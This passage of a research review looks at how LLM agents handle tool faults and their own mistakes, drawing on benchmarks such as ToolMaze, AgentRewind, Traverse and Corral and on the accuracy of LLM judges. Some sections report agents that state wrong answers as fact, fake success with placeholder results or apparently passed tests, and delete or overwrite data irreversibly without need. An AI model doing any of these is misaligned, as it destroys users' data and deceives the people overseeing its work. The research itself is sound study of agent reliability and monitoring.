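When Liu and colleagues blocked the same tools in different ways, all four models they tested did worst when the tools returned a wrong value without an error message. Other researchers have compared such silent faults with loud ones, which produce an error.

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also varies whether a fault is temporary or permanent. Its benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools. An agent counts as recovering if it retries after a temporary fault, switches to another route after a permanent one, or stops when no route exists. The average recovery rates below come from runs in which the prompt warned the agent that tools might fail.

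| Fault | Loud | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary | 81% | 28% |
| Permanent | 38% | 18% |

The warning greatly helped some models. With temporary silent faults, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 7% of tasks without the warning and 43% with it, compared with 71% when its tools worked. It could evidently detect many of these faults but usually didn't look for them unprompted.

Zhu and colleagues also found that recovery improved more slowly than ordinary success as models got larger. Across six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 18 percentage points in ordinary success but only 5 in recovery. The sample is small, and the models differ in more than size.

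*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) examines what agents do when they don't recover. Four agents worked on 30 tasks with real files and databases, in 2,100 runs with faults. In 45.6% of runs the agent gave the right answer, in 37.1% it reported failure or gave no result, and in 17.3% it stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. In one case, a tool returned only half the rows of a table, and the agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

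Wrong answers were most common when a tool returned partial data, at 38.3%. The rate was 15.3% when the agent lacked permission to read a file, but agents found the right answer in only 6.6% of those runs and admitted failure in most of the others. An explicit error is therefore easier to notice than partial data, but not always easier to recover from.

In a separate test, Kaynar and colleagues changed only what the faulty tool returned, not which tool failed or when. Agents gave wrong answers in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned partial data and in 16.0% when it returned an explicit refusal.

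Kaynar and colleagues call all these wrong answers "fabrication", but when an agent correctly adds up incomplete data, its mistake is failing to check that the data are complete, not making something up. This may be why an instruction never to fabricate reduced wrong answers after several kinds of error message but not after partial data. They also had a second, stronger model monitor the agent, backed by code that compared the agent's answers with the tool outputs. Right answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and wrong ones fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. With partial data, wrong answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, because an answer based on half a table still matches what the tool returned.

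These recovery rates are not limited to tasks the model completed in a normal run. Llama-3.1-8B gave the right answer in only 18.9% of runs with injected faults, but some of its failures may have been on tasks it could not do even without a fault.

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) records a tool's responses in a normal run, then replays them with one response changed, so the runs it compares are more closely matched. Five agents passed 92% of tests with execution faults such as timeouts and permission errors, but 48% of tests with stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data. When the tool answered a question about India's current population with the 2011 census figure, three of the five agents presented it as current. The difference in recovery may be smaller than the difference in pass rates, because an agent could pass many of the execution tests by reporting the error without finishing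 the task.

Mazumder and Lia also tested fixes on the weakest agent. Automatic retries raised its pass rate on timeouts from 30% to 100%, but barely helped with stale data, since a second call returns the same old figure. The lost acknowledgement in *UndoBench* is harder to classify, because the agent sees the timeout but can't tell from it whether the payment went through. If it did, a retry can turn a harmless network fault into a double charge.

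### ReAct and Reflexion under faults

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) did not find that silent faults were worse than explicit errors. Agents passed 78 of 80 runs when tools returned partial data and 75 of 80 when tools refused requests for exceeding a rate limit. The difference is only three runs, and the missing data may not matter in simple tasks such as booking a meeting.

Gupta also compared two scaffolds. ReAct agents, which reason before each action, recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%). Reflexion agents, which also write reflections on their failures, recovered from 35 of 52 (67%) and needed more extra tool calls per fault. Gupta attributes this to ReAct's simpler retry logic, which is plausible because retrying often fixes a timeout, and an agent that looks for a deeper lesson may abandon a good plan.

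But the 14-point difference has a 95% margin of error of about 17 points, so it could easily be chance. The software also chose faults at random, so the scaffolds did not face the same ones. The experiment used 20 short tasks and two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Reflection might be more useful in a long task, where a mistaken plan is more likely to cause failure than a slow network.

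### Checkpoints and rollback

Reflection can change an agent's plan, but it doesn't repair damaged files. AgentRewind, built by Zhuang and colleagues, saves the conversation and files at each of the model's decisions so that the agent can return to an earlier point in its run. When the agent judges that it can't make further progress, it chooses a checkpoint and writes a note about what it has learned. The software then restores the files and conversation to that checkpoint and adds the note.

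In one task, the agent had to repair an astronomy library and build a catalogue of images while leaving six deliberately damaged test files unchanged. It ran the catalogue program in the wrong mode, which overwrote the six files with valid images. An agent that could only continue after the mistake made new damaged files, but they didn't match the originals. An agent that started over after each failure got the originals back but lost its repairs to the library, and failed in all 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to just before it ran the program, kept its repairs, chose the right mode and completed the task.

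On 82 engineering tasks, AgentRewind raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. In two other scaffolds, it raised success rates by 23 and 16 percentage points. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 the gain was much smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%. There was less room for improvement there, but the 82 tasks are also unusually well suited to rollback. Each has a series of requirements that affect the same files, and many of the operations can't be undone with ordinary tools. The benchmark also described the first unmet requirement after each failed submission. Without such feedback, an agent might not realise it should go back.

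Zhuang and colleagues also ran a paired experiment on the agents' own mistakes. They took 50 runs that had become stuck and resumed each one twice from the same state, once with AgentRewind and once without. Agents recovered in 15 runs with AgentRewind and in four without it. Continuing without AgentRewind had already failed repeatedly in all 50 runs, so the comparison doesn't show how the two methods would do on mistakes that are easier to repair. Ríos-García and colleagues also start agents from failed trajectories, to study scientific reasoning.

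The benefit depends on restoring the files and the conversation together. When the software restored only the conversation, the agent's record no longer matched its files, and success fell to 43.9%, lower than with no rollback. When the software restored the files but left the failed attempt in the conversation, success was 65.9%. This fits Sinha and colleagues' finding that mistakes in the context lead to more mistakes. Removing the notes also lowered success, to 51.2%.

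AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's workspace. It can't recall an email or reverse a payment, so it would not help with the duplicate charges in *UndoBench*.

### Artificial faults and real mistakes

Broken tools are easy to simulate but don't cause most failures. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues looked for the original fault in real failed runs. In 42% of cases, the agent had made a wrong decision even though it had enough information. In another 26% it had fabricated something, such as a check it never performed, and in 11% it had misread or dropped an observation. Broken tools and all other causes accounted for the remaining cases, about a fifth of the total.

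An agent's own mistake is harder to notice than a tool failure because it often produces no error message and the reasoning that led to it is still in the context. In 72% of GPT-5.4's failures in *PlanBench-XL* without blocked tools, the agent made some progress, called a tool that didn't help and never made progress again. Before 78% of the unhelpful calls in failed runs, the models had already found a tool that would have moved the task forward.

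Researchers have tried to make test faults more realistic. *CORRECT* (2025) generates errors using examples that people identified in real runs. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes MCP-Atlas, which runs tasks on live services that produce real rate limits and format errors. These faults are more realistic, but researchers can't choose when they occur.

*AndroidFlux* (2026) starts with a real mistake by a phone-using agent. It gives 18 agents the same history and phone state from just after the mistake, without telling them anything is wrong. An agent passes only if it repairs the damage and finishes the task. The shared starting point makes the comparison fair, but an agent may find another model's mistake easier or harder to spot than its own.

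*GTAGym* (2026) instead follows agents after their own first mistake in a video game. Agents recovered within ten decisions in 31.7% of 565 cases. The rate was 65.7% for Astra, 49.3% for Sol, and between 21% and 26% for the other four models. However, recovery required only renewed progress, not a completed task. As in the self-correction experiments, each model also faced different mistakes.

*LEAF* (2026) examines which part of recovery is hardest for AI agents that control robots. After a failed attempt, new agents tried the same task with different amounts of information about the failure. Those that knew only that the attempt had failed repeated the same mistake, such as never removing a transparent lid. When the researchers revealed the cause, frontier models could carry out the repair. On tasks where the failure was hard to see, agents claimed success in 85% of failed attempts. An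 error message from a broken tool at least shows the agent that something is wrong, so experiments that inject faults this obvious probably overstate how well agents recover from their own mistakes.

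## Step-by-step study of failed runs

Agents' own mistakes are harder to study than broken tools because nobody knows in advance where they will occur. Researchers have to collect ordinary runs and read them step by step. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* for 2,518 successful and failed runs, of which 1,851 came from Terminal-Bench, 565 from versions of SWE-bench and 102 from BixBench. They call the Terminal-Bench runs "computer use", although the agents typed commands rather than clicking through windows. They also released Traverse, a set of 1,423 labelled runs for testing whether models can find other models' mistakes.

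### Marking the first mistake

In Traverse, annotators judge the agent's thought and action at each step, but not the result it sees. They mark a step as wrong if it meets three conditions:

- The agent commits to something that changes the state of the task, so merely reading a file can't be a mistake.
- The decision is wrong given what the agent knew at the time.
- The decision leads away from any route that could still solve the task.

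The first mistake is the earliest step that meets all three. In the mouse experiment, it would probably be the step where the agent compares the groups on the assumption that 1 marks the mice with the deletion. But the agent hadn't opened the file that shows this is wrong, so an annotator could argue that the assumption was reasonable at that point, and that the agent first went wrong later, when it ignored the deleted gene's odd activity.

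Two annotators marked each run independently, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two agreed fairly well on whether a run contained a mistake (kappa of 0.77) and on which step was the mistake (0.73).

Rahman and colleagues took many of their step labels from existing collections for software engineering and computer use, then checked and standardized them. One of these collections comes from *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026). Its annotators had the reference solution and worked backwards from the failing test, asking at each stage which earlier step had caused the error. The Traverse definition excludes this use of hindsight, but the labels may still partly reflect it.

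The third condition, taken literally, would also make recovery impossible. In practice, Rahman and colleagues count an agent as having recovered if it makes a first mistake and still solves the task. The marked mistakes therefore range from harmless to fatal.

### After the first mistake

Agents recovered in 30.5% of the runs with a first mistake. In 38.5% of these runs, they never noticed the mistake, according to language models that read their subsequent reasoning. In 72.6%, they kept acting or declared the task finished. When agents did notice the mistake, an error message had usually alerted them. They caught it when nothing was visibly broken in only about one run in seven.

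Rahman and colleagues use the term "failure signature" for cases where an agent doesn't notice a mistake, carries on and doesn't recover. This happened in only 13.7% of runs with a first mistake, so it doesn't describe a typical failure. The rate is also below the roughly 19% we would expect if the three behaviors were unrelated.

The recovery rate depends heavily on which tasks are in the sample. Agents recovered in 72% of the software runs and 19% of the computer-use runs. The overall rate is so low because about three quarters of the runs with a mistake were computer-use runs.

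The measured recovery rate also depends on what counts as a mistake. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied 1,794 Terminal-Bench runs and found that agents had recovered from at least one error in 71% of the successful ones. In Traverse, only 23% of successful computer-use runs have a mistake marked in them. Both teams took many of their runs from the *CodeTracer* collection, so differences between the agents probably don't explain most of this gap. It is more likely due to Zhao and colleagues counting any problematic step that the agent later corrected. Agents seem to fix small errors often but rarely recover from serious ones.

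About 43% of the failed runs have no first mistake. Rahman and colleagues interpret these as failures that build up gradually through several weak decisions. In software engineering, where half of the failed runs are of this kind, another possible explanation is that the tests are faulty and some of the agents did nothing wrong. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, one of the versions used here, are broken.

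### The role of feedback

Software agents failed to notice 76% of their first mistakes but recovered far more often than computer-use agents, which usually noticed theirs. Rahman and colleagues attribute this difference to the environment. In a software project, a failing test can reveal a fault the agent overlooked in its own reasoning, and a passing test can confirm the repair. They argue that terminal tasks provide less of this feedback, so an agent may know something is wrong without being able to fix it.

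This explanation is plausible, because pass rates in *LongCLI-Bench* more than doubled when researchers added test results to the same tasks. But Rahman and colleagues compared different tasks that differ in more than feedback. Agents in a terminal also see error messages and can write their own tests.

The software mistakes may also have been less serious. The table shows how often agents solved the task in each kind of run. The second row is calculated from the study's other figures.

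| Runs | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| With a first mistake | 72% | 19% |
| With no marked mistake | about 76% | about 51% |
| Mistake noticed | 76% | 18% |
| Mistake not noticed | 76% | 16% |

In software engineering, a marked mistake made almost no difference to the result. An agent that edits the wrong line can usually change it back, and some of the marked mistakes may never have been likely to cause failure. If so, the 72% recovery rate overstates how often the agents repaired a mistake that mattered.

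The last two rows suggest that noticing a mistake didn't help either, but agents may be more likely to notice serious mistakes, which are also the hardest to repair. To measure the effect of noticing, researchers would have to tell some agents about their mistakes and not others. Both software figures in those rows are above the overall 72%, so some runs must be missing from the comparison.

Rahman and colleagues call their findings on recovery, noticing and differences between domains "directional" because they rest on smaller samples than the rest of the study. They list further analyses of these findings as pending. They found the same general pattern with four scaffolds and conclude that the scaffold matters less than the task and its feedback. This comparison is also weak, because the scaffolds did not all run on the same tasks.

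### Root errors and their consequences

The most common mistakes differ from the ones that start a failure. Rahman and colleagues used a language model to sort 6,967 mistakes from the software and computer-use runs into ten families. The model also labeled each one as a root error (a new mistake) or a consequence of an earlier mistake.

Mistakes in carrying out actions, such as invalid or repeated commands, made up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes. The model classed about a third of them as root errors. Reasoning and planning mistakes made up 35% of all mistakes and 46% of first mistakes. Of the reasoning mistakes alone, such as false assumptions about the code, 69% were root errors.

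Suppose an agent wrongly assumes that a program is installed and then runs five commands that need it. A simple count of errors would include five bad commands and one bad assumption, so a developer who relied on it might try to improve how the agent writes commands instead of fixing the assumption.

The share of root errors fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last. Rahman and colleagues take this as a sign that agents' errors increasingly result from earlier ones. But the method itself produces part of the fall, because a run's first mistake can't result from an earlier one, while a judge could attribute a late mistake to many earlier ones. A second language model agreed moderately well with the first on which errors were roots (a kappa of 0.64) but poorly on the exact type of mistake (0.30), so only the broad categories are reliable.

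Zhao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about where failures start. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted their labels, and two people checked each failed run. In 58% of failures, the agent misused or failed to check available information, and in 33% it lacked the knowledge or skill for the task. The most common single cause was acting on an unverified assumption, at 31%.

In one run, an agent had to build a website inside a code repository. Its command to enter the repository failed without an error message. The agent assumed it had worked and wrote every page in the wrong folder. The first error message appeared 21 steps after the mistake, at step 23, when the agent tried to save the finished site to the repository. Like the agent that misread the column, it could have checked its assumption with one simple command.

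### Errors that follow errors

Wrong steps tend to cluster. In software engineering, Rahman and colleagues found that 3.0% of steps following a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps following a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. They conclude that one error makes the next 11 to 14 times more likely.

The same pattern could appear even if no error caused another. Suppose each step in a run has the same chance of being wrong, whatever happened before. This chance is 50% in the 8% of runs where the task is too hard for the agent, and 1% in the others. If all runs are equally long, 3.1% of the steps that follow a correct step will be wrong, compared with 41% of those that follow a wrong one. A wrong step here only indicates that the run is probably one of the hard ones.

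The example is extreme, but tasks differ greatly in difficulty. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that predict whether a run will fail. One predictor used no data from the run itself, only how often the same agent had failed in its other attempts at the task. Across 80,036 coding runs, it had an AUROC of 0.945, meaning that it gave a failed run a higher risk than a successful one 94.5% of the time. It did no better than chance at distinguishing between two attempts at the same task by the same agent.

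Some of the clustering may come from how steps are labelled. If an agent repeats a useless command five times, several steps are marked as wrong for what is arguably one mistake. The *CodeTracer* annotators also traced chains of linked errors back from the failed test, which could have led them to mark neighbouring steps together.

Experiments provide better evidence that errors cause further errors. Cuadron and Gupta's coding agents did worse when their starting code contained an undetected mistake, and Sinha and colleagues' models did worse when their history contained wrong answers. Neither experiment shows how much of the 11- to 14-fold increase in Traverse comes from this effect. Comparing repeated runs of one agent on one task would remove differences in task difficulty from the Traverse figures, but a bad early plan could still cause several later errors that don't cause one another.

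### Evidence that agents ignored

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues asked whether failing agents had the information they needed to correct themselves. They studied 95 failed multi-agent runs, mostly on research questions. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence contradicting the agents' error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on that evidence. For example, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

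Rahman and colleagues found that agents often failed to notice their mistakes, while Wang and colleagues found that they often had the evidence to do so. Together, these results suggest a failure of verification rather than a lack of information. But Wang and colleagues used Claude to annotate the runs and have no measure of how well its annotations agree with human ones. Contradicting evidence is also easier to recognise when you already know that the run failed.

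When agents responded to a problem, they usually changed their next action but kept the belief behind it, so the problem returned in another form. Wang and colleagues found no response that fully removed the original fault, largely because they studied only failed runs and recorded the fault that led to each failure. In several of these runs, the agent had repaired a different mistake earlier.

In 37 of 88 runs, Wang and colleagues also traced the failure to a step before the one that human annotators had marked as decisive, often because the plan already contained a wrong assumption and the agents merely acted on it at the marked step. They judged that returning the agents to their state just before the fault would have been enough for recovery in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agents would probably have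 repeated it. AgentRewind partly avoids this problem by giving the agent a note about what went wrong.

Zhao and colleagues found error signals in about the same share of successful and failed runs (74% and 72%). When signals appeared, agents responded to at least one in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones. The comparison is somewhat biased against the failed runs because it counts only responses made before recovery became impossible. In a typical failed run, recovery became impossible around step 12, but the first visible signal came around step 16.

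*CodeTracer* excluded runs that timed out, and Zhao and colleagues excluded incomplete runs. These exclusions leave out an important group of failures, since time-outs ended most of the unsolved runs in the original Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench.

### Harm and faked success

An agent can solve its task and still cause damage. In one run that Rahman and colleagues describe, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark scored the run as solved because its tests checked only the project.

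The researchers searched all the runs for unsafe actions and had a language model review the candidates. The model flagged 65, mostly overwritten files, deleted data and destroyed databases. It classified all of them as unnecessary and 75% as irreversible. In 97% of cases the agent had not acknowledged any risk.

Irreversible, destructive actions were rare in successful runs. Of roughly 1,150 solved runs, one judging model flagged such an action in 3 and another flagged one in 14. Terminal tasks run in sealed-off containers, where an agent may have reason to treat files as disposable. The rate could differ on a real company's computers, where even 1% would be serious.

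Step labels are a poor way to find this kind of harm. Of the unsafe actions, 54% occurred in steps that annotators had marked as correct, because an agent can delete someone else's data without straying from its own goal. ThinkingBox checks what should not have changed, which would catch some of these cases if its designers had included the right files in the checks.

Rahman and colleagues also found agents that faked success. Some handed in placeholder results, while others made it look as if a run had finished or a test had passed. This was most common in open-ended tasks that resemble scientific work, where no program checks the result. Zhao and colleagues found faked success in 26% of failed runs on terminal tasks. In 84% of those cases, it began at or after the point where the agent could no longer recover, so it was usually a response to failure rather than its cause. A claim of success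 late in a run that has gone wrong is therefore weak evidence that the agent recovered.

### Language models as judges

People can't read every run, so developers would like language models to find the mistakes. Rahman and colleagues gave six models complete runs from Traverse and asked each for the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if there was none. The first three columns of results show how often each model named exactly the right step in runs with a mistake. The last two columns show how often each model reported a mistake in software runs that did and did not contain one. The final column is calculated from the study's precision figures.

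| Judge | Software | Computer use | Science | Reported a mistake when there was one | Reported a mistake when there was none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27% | 30% | 58% | 71% | about 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 22% | 32% | 63% | 82% | about 55% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19% | 23% | 53% | 74% | about 54% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 28% | 37% | 66% | about 39% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12% | 32% | 50% | 62% | about 34% |
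| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7% | 25% | 39% | 32% | about 17% |

No judge found the first mistake in more than a third of the software or computer-use runs. The judges did better on the science runs, which are much shorter. Their answers were often close, and GPT-5.5's score on software rose from 22% to 49% when an answer within three steps of the first mistake counted as correct. Human annotators also disagree about the exact step, so a perfect score is not a realistic target.

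On software tasks, GPT-5.5 caught most of the flawed runs but also wrongly flagged over half of the sound ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged few sound runs but missed two thirds of the flawed ones. This difference largely disappeared on computer-use tasks, where Opus caught 92% of the flawed runs and wrongly flagged about half of the sound ones.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that judges are much better at telling whether a run went wrong than where, but even the best judges detected flawed runs only slightly better than flagging every run would have. The study measures detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of flawed runs a judge catches with the share of its warnings that are right. The best F1 for computer use was 88%, but because three quarters of those runs contained a mistake, flagging all of them would have scored 86%. On software, flagging every run would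 have scored about 68%, and only GPT-5.5 did better, with 70%.

Newer models may not be much better at locating mistakes. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on Who&When, a collection of failed runs by groups of agents. The models found the decisive step in 43% to 52% of short runs, which averaged 9 steps, and in 25% to 39% of longer ones, which averaged 29. The longer runs are also a flawed test. Wang and colleagues found that 45% of them had crashed when a provider's content filter blocked a model call. In nearly all of these, the scaffold then printed a final answer that no agent had produced, yet the human annotators usually blamed one of the agents.

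Judges' internal activity may also contain relevant information that their answers don't reflect. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small open models as the models processed the runs. With Qwen 2.5 7B, a classifier found the decisive step in 48% of short runs, while the model's answers were right in at most 14%. Unlike the model, the classifier had learned from labelled examples, which could have taught it where mistakes usually occur.

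The way a run is presented also affects how accurately a judge can diagnose it. In *CodeTracer*, Li and colleagues organised each run into a tree that separates steps that change something from steps that only gather information. With this tree and a tool for inspecting individual steps, GPT-5's F1 for finding the steps that contributed to a failure rose from 19% to 48%.

In *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges can tell when a competent-looking run did the wrong thing. They recorded people carrying out pairs of similar computer tasks, then swapped the instructions. In one recording, the person draws a pentagon and exports a finished logo, but the swapped instruction was to draw a triangle. GPT-5.5 did best on the harder tasks, averaging 80.9% accuracy across valid and mismatched recordings. It rejected 28% of the valid ones and accepted 10% of the mismatched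 ones, so it was again too strict. Tools for searching the screenshots raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 12 percentage points but lowered Qwen 3.6 27B's by 7.

### Scout, a trained verifier

Rahman and colleagues also trained Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters, to find mistakes, using 1,904 labelled software and computer-use runs. A larger model, given the correct labels, first wrote an explanation of why each step was right or wrong, and Scout learned to imitate these explanations. Scout was then trained by reinforcement learning, receiving a reward for each analysis it wrote.

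Most steps are correct, so a careless reward would teach the model to approve everything. For a run with mistakes, the reward is

r = 0.7 · R_c · R_i + 0.3 · V

Here R_c is the share of correct steps that Scout labels correct, R_i is the share of wrong steps that it labels wrong, and V is 1 if it correctly judges that the run contains a mistake. If Scout approves every step, R_c is 1 and R_i is 0, so their product is 0, whereas their average would be 0.5. If it catches two of three wrong steps and approves 24 of 27 correct ones, the product is 0.59.

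Scout located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger judges on runs it had not seen in training. Rahman and colleagues then used it to choose among several finished attempts at the same task. This raised success on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 to 90.2%. When Gemini 3.1 Pro chose from the same attempts, success was 84.3%. The benchmark has only 89 tasks, so Scout's lead over Gemini is about five tasks.

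The gains were smaller elsewhere. On SWE-bench Verified, Scout reached 78.0%, compared with 75.6% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 and 76.8% for one by Gemini 3.5 Flash. On BixBench, success rose from 50.1% to 53.2%. The BixBench result is the best evidence that Scout's skill generalizes, because Scout's training included no science runs. On the other two benchmarks, Scout may have benefited from training on similar tasks.

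A trained verifier can also learn quirks of its labelled data. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined a benchmark whose designers had inserted errors into runs. In one set of text games, the agent's written reasoning always stopped right after the inserted error. Models trained on the labels found the error at least 99.7% of the time, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps. Models without this training lost at most 9 points. Traverse uses naturally occurring mistakes, so it should not have this flaw, but Scout could still have learned the annotators' habits.

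Rahman and colleagues hope that a verifier like Scout could eventually warn an agent while it is still working. That is harder than choosing among finished runs, because the verifier can't see how the run ends. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read unfinished runs and report whether recovery had become impossible. Even when given the task's requirements, it caught only 29% of the cases where recovery was impossible, and it rarely gave advance warning. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that early warnings could barely distinguish good from bad attempts at the same task, with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.55. They estimate that stopping runs early would save resources only once the AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93.

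## The Corral study of scientific reasoning in agents

An agent can avoid obvious mistakes and still reason badly, for example by settling on the first explanation that fits its data. In April 2026 Ríos-García and colleagues published a study of whether agents propose explanations, test them and revise them when the evidence goes against them, as scientists are supposed to. They ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in chemistry, materials science and physics, using their own software, Corral. They conclude that agents carry out scientific procedures without reasoning scientifically, that this is mainly due to the underlying model, and that a better scaffold alone can't fix it. Their data support the first conclusion better than the one about scaffolds.

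### Eight kinds of laboratory work

The tasks come from eight domains. In four, the agent follows a fairly well-defined workflow, in which it simulates how atoms move in a material, builds a model of a molecule on a catalyst's surface, trains a program to predict the properties of materials, or operates a real atomic force microscope, which maps a surface with a fine tip. Three are "hypothesis-driven", meaning the agent has to infer something hidden, such as the structure of a molecule from its spectra, the ions in a solution, or the layout of a circuit from resistance measurements. In the last domain, retrosynthesis, the agent plans how to make a molecule from ingredients it can buy within a budget. Most domains have several levels of difficulty, called scopes.

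The three models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. Each ran in two simple scaffolds, ReAct and "tool-calling". The tool-calling scaffold passes commands through the model provider's standard interface and, unlike ReAct, doesn't ask for written reasoning. The runs were short compared with those in most long-horizon benchmarks. Agents could call the model 20 to 40 times per task, and they sent an average of 15 to 39 messages per run, depending on the domain.

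### Identifying unknown ions

In the ion task, the agent gets a solution of unknown metal ions and has to name them. It can mix solutions, filter off a solid, measure acidity or hold a sample in a flame, and it can look up the colours that different ions produce. The software calculates each result from chemical equilibria instead of following a script, so the agent can try combinations that the designers didn't plan for. The easiest level has three to five candidate ions, and the hardest has 15 or more, including some that react alike, such as silver and mercury. The sample is limited, and each flame test uses up a millilitre.

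Suppose the agent adds a chloride solution to a sample and a white solid forms. The sample could contain silver, lead or one form of mercury, and the agent guesses silver. Adding more chloride would waste the sample, because all three ions give the same result. Ammonia is a much better test, since silver's solid dissolves in it, mercury's turns black and lead's stays white. If the solid turns black, the agent should drop silver and propose mercury. If only part of the solid dissolves, it should consider that the sample contains both silver and lead. Ideally, it then confirms the new hypothesis with a different kind of test.

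The grader checks only the list of ions, so an agent that saw the white solid and immediately answered "silver" would sometimes be right and get full marks. Ríos-García and colleagues therefore also examined how agents reached their answers.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on this task. With ReAct, it identified the ions in 60% of runs at the easiest level, 46% at the middle level and 28% at the hardest. Neither of the other models exceeded 16% at any level. Workflow tasks were often much easier. Claude built the catalyst surface correctly in every run, and GPT-4o did so in at least 87%.

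### Estimating what drives success

To find out why some agents succeed more than others, the researchers first measured each model's abilities outside the tasks. Experts wrote multiple-choice questions for every domain, some testing knowledge (which of these oxides is white and insoluble in water?) and some testing reasoning (given these observations of a salt, which statement must be true?). The researchers then applied item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates ability and question difficulty together. The probability that model j answers question i correctly is

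P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_i(θ_j − b_i)))

Here θ_j is the model's ability, b_i is the question's difficulty, and a_i is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. In every domain, each model gets one θ for knowledge and one for reasoning.

A regression then uses these abilities to predict p, an agent's chance of success on a task:

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = β + λθ_K + ψθ_R + (domain and scope) + (task) + (scaffold) + (other settings)

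The slopes for knowledge (λ) and reasoning (ψ) can differ for each combination of domain and scope. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation in predicted success, domain and scope for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

The abstract attributes the 41.4% to the "base model", meaning the underlying model, although it is the share for reasoning ability. An appendix combines knowledge and reasoning into a single component for the model's identity, with a share of 45.2%. "Base model" may be the safer label, because the analysis can't distinguish reasoning ability from other differences between the models, such as how reliably they format a command. With only three models, the regression has three average scores to fit for each combination of domain and scope, and its starting level and two slopes can be adjusted to match almost any three scores.

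### Why the scaffold's share is so small

The share of variance attributed to models or scaffolds depends on how much the tested models differ from one another and how much the tested scaffolds do. Suppose three models have effects of −2, 0 and 2 on the regression's dependent variable, and two scaffolds have effects of −0.25 and 0.25. If nothing else varies, the scaffold accounts for 2% of the variance. If the models' effects are instead −0.5, 0 and 0.5, the scaffold accounts for 27%, even though the scaffolds' effects are unchanged.

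The models in this study differed widely, but both scaffolds were minimal. Neither had a separate planning stage, a way to summarise earlier work or a second agent to check the first. LamaLab's *Corral* documentation also lists a planner and a reflection scaffold, but the study didn't include them. Ríos-García and colleagues write in their limitations section that their scores reflect what minimal scaffolds achieve rather than what is achievable in general. That is hard to reconcile with the claim in their abstract that scaffold engineering can't repair the failures. Studies of richer scaffolds have also found much larger effects.

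Even these two scaffolds made a large difference to one model's success rate. The table shows the unweighted average of the published success rates across all 17 combinations of domain and scope.

| Model | ReAct | Tool calling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4% | 32% |

GPT-OSS-120B was by far the worst model with ReAct, but overtook GPT-4o with tool calling. On the catalyst task, its success rate went from 0% to 100%. A likely reason is that formatting errors, such as a missing closing tag or an invalid command, affected 41% of its runs. The researchers deliberately didn't add software to catch and retry these commands.

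The regression largely misses this because it estimates a single effect for each scaffold across all models. A scaffold that greatly helps one model and slightly hurts two others has a modest effect on average. Ríos-García and colleagues tried eight versions of the regression, but none lets a scaffold's effect vary by model.

The Corral study does show that its result is stable in other ways. Across all eight versions of the analysis, the language model accounted for 31% to 46% of the variance, while the scaffold, the detail of the tool descriptions and the type of task score together accounted for less than 4%. The preferred version also predicts success rates on individual tasks with an R² above 0.95. But that check averages over models and scaffolds, so it wouldn't reveal a scaffold that suits only some models. GPT-OSS-120B's formatting errors aren't failures of scientific reasoning, so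 they don't show whether a scaffold can improve the reasoning itself.

Corral counts tools as part of the environment rather than the scaffold, so better tools wouldn't add to the scaffold's share. *Task Alignment Outweighs Framework Choice in Scientific LLM Agents*, a 2025 paper on an earlier version of Corral with four environments, also found little difference between ReAct and tool calling. Success depended much more on how well the tools matched the task. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026), in *Before Agents Decide*, use a broader definition of a scaffold that includes tools and interfaces, and argue that these limit what evidence an agent can gather. In the ion task, for instance, an agent couldn't tell silver from mercury, however well it reasoned, without a reagent that reacts differently with the two.

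### Turning runs into graphs

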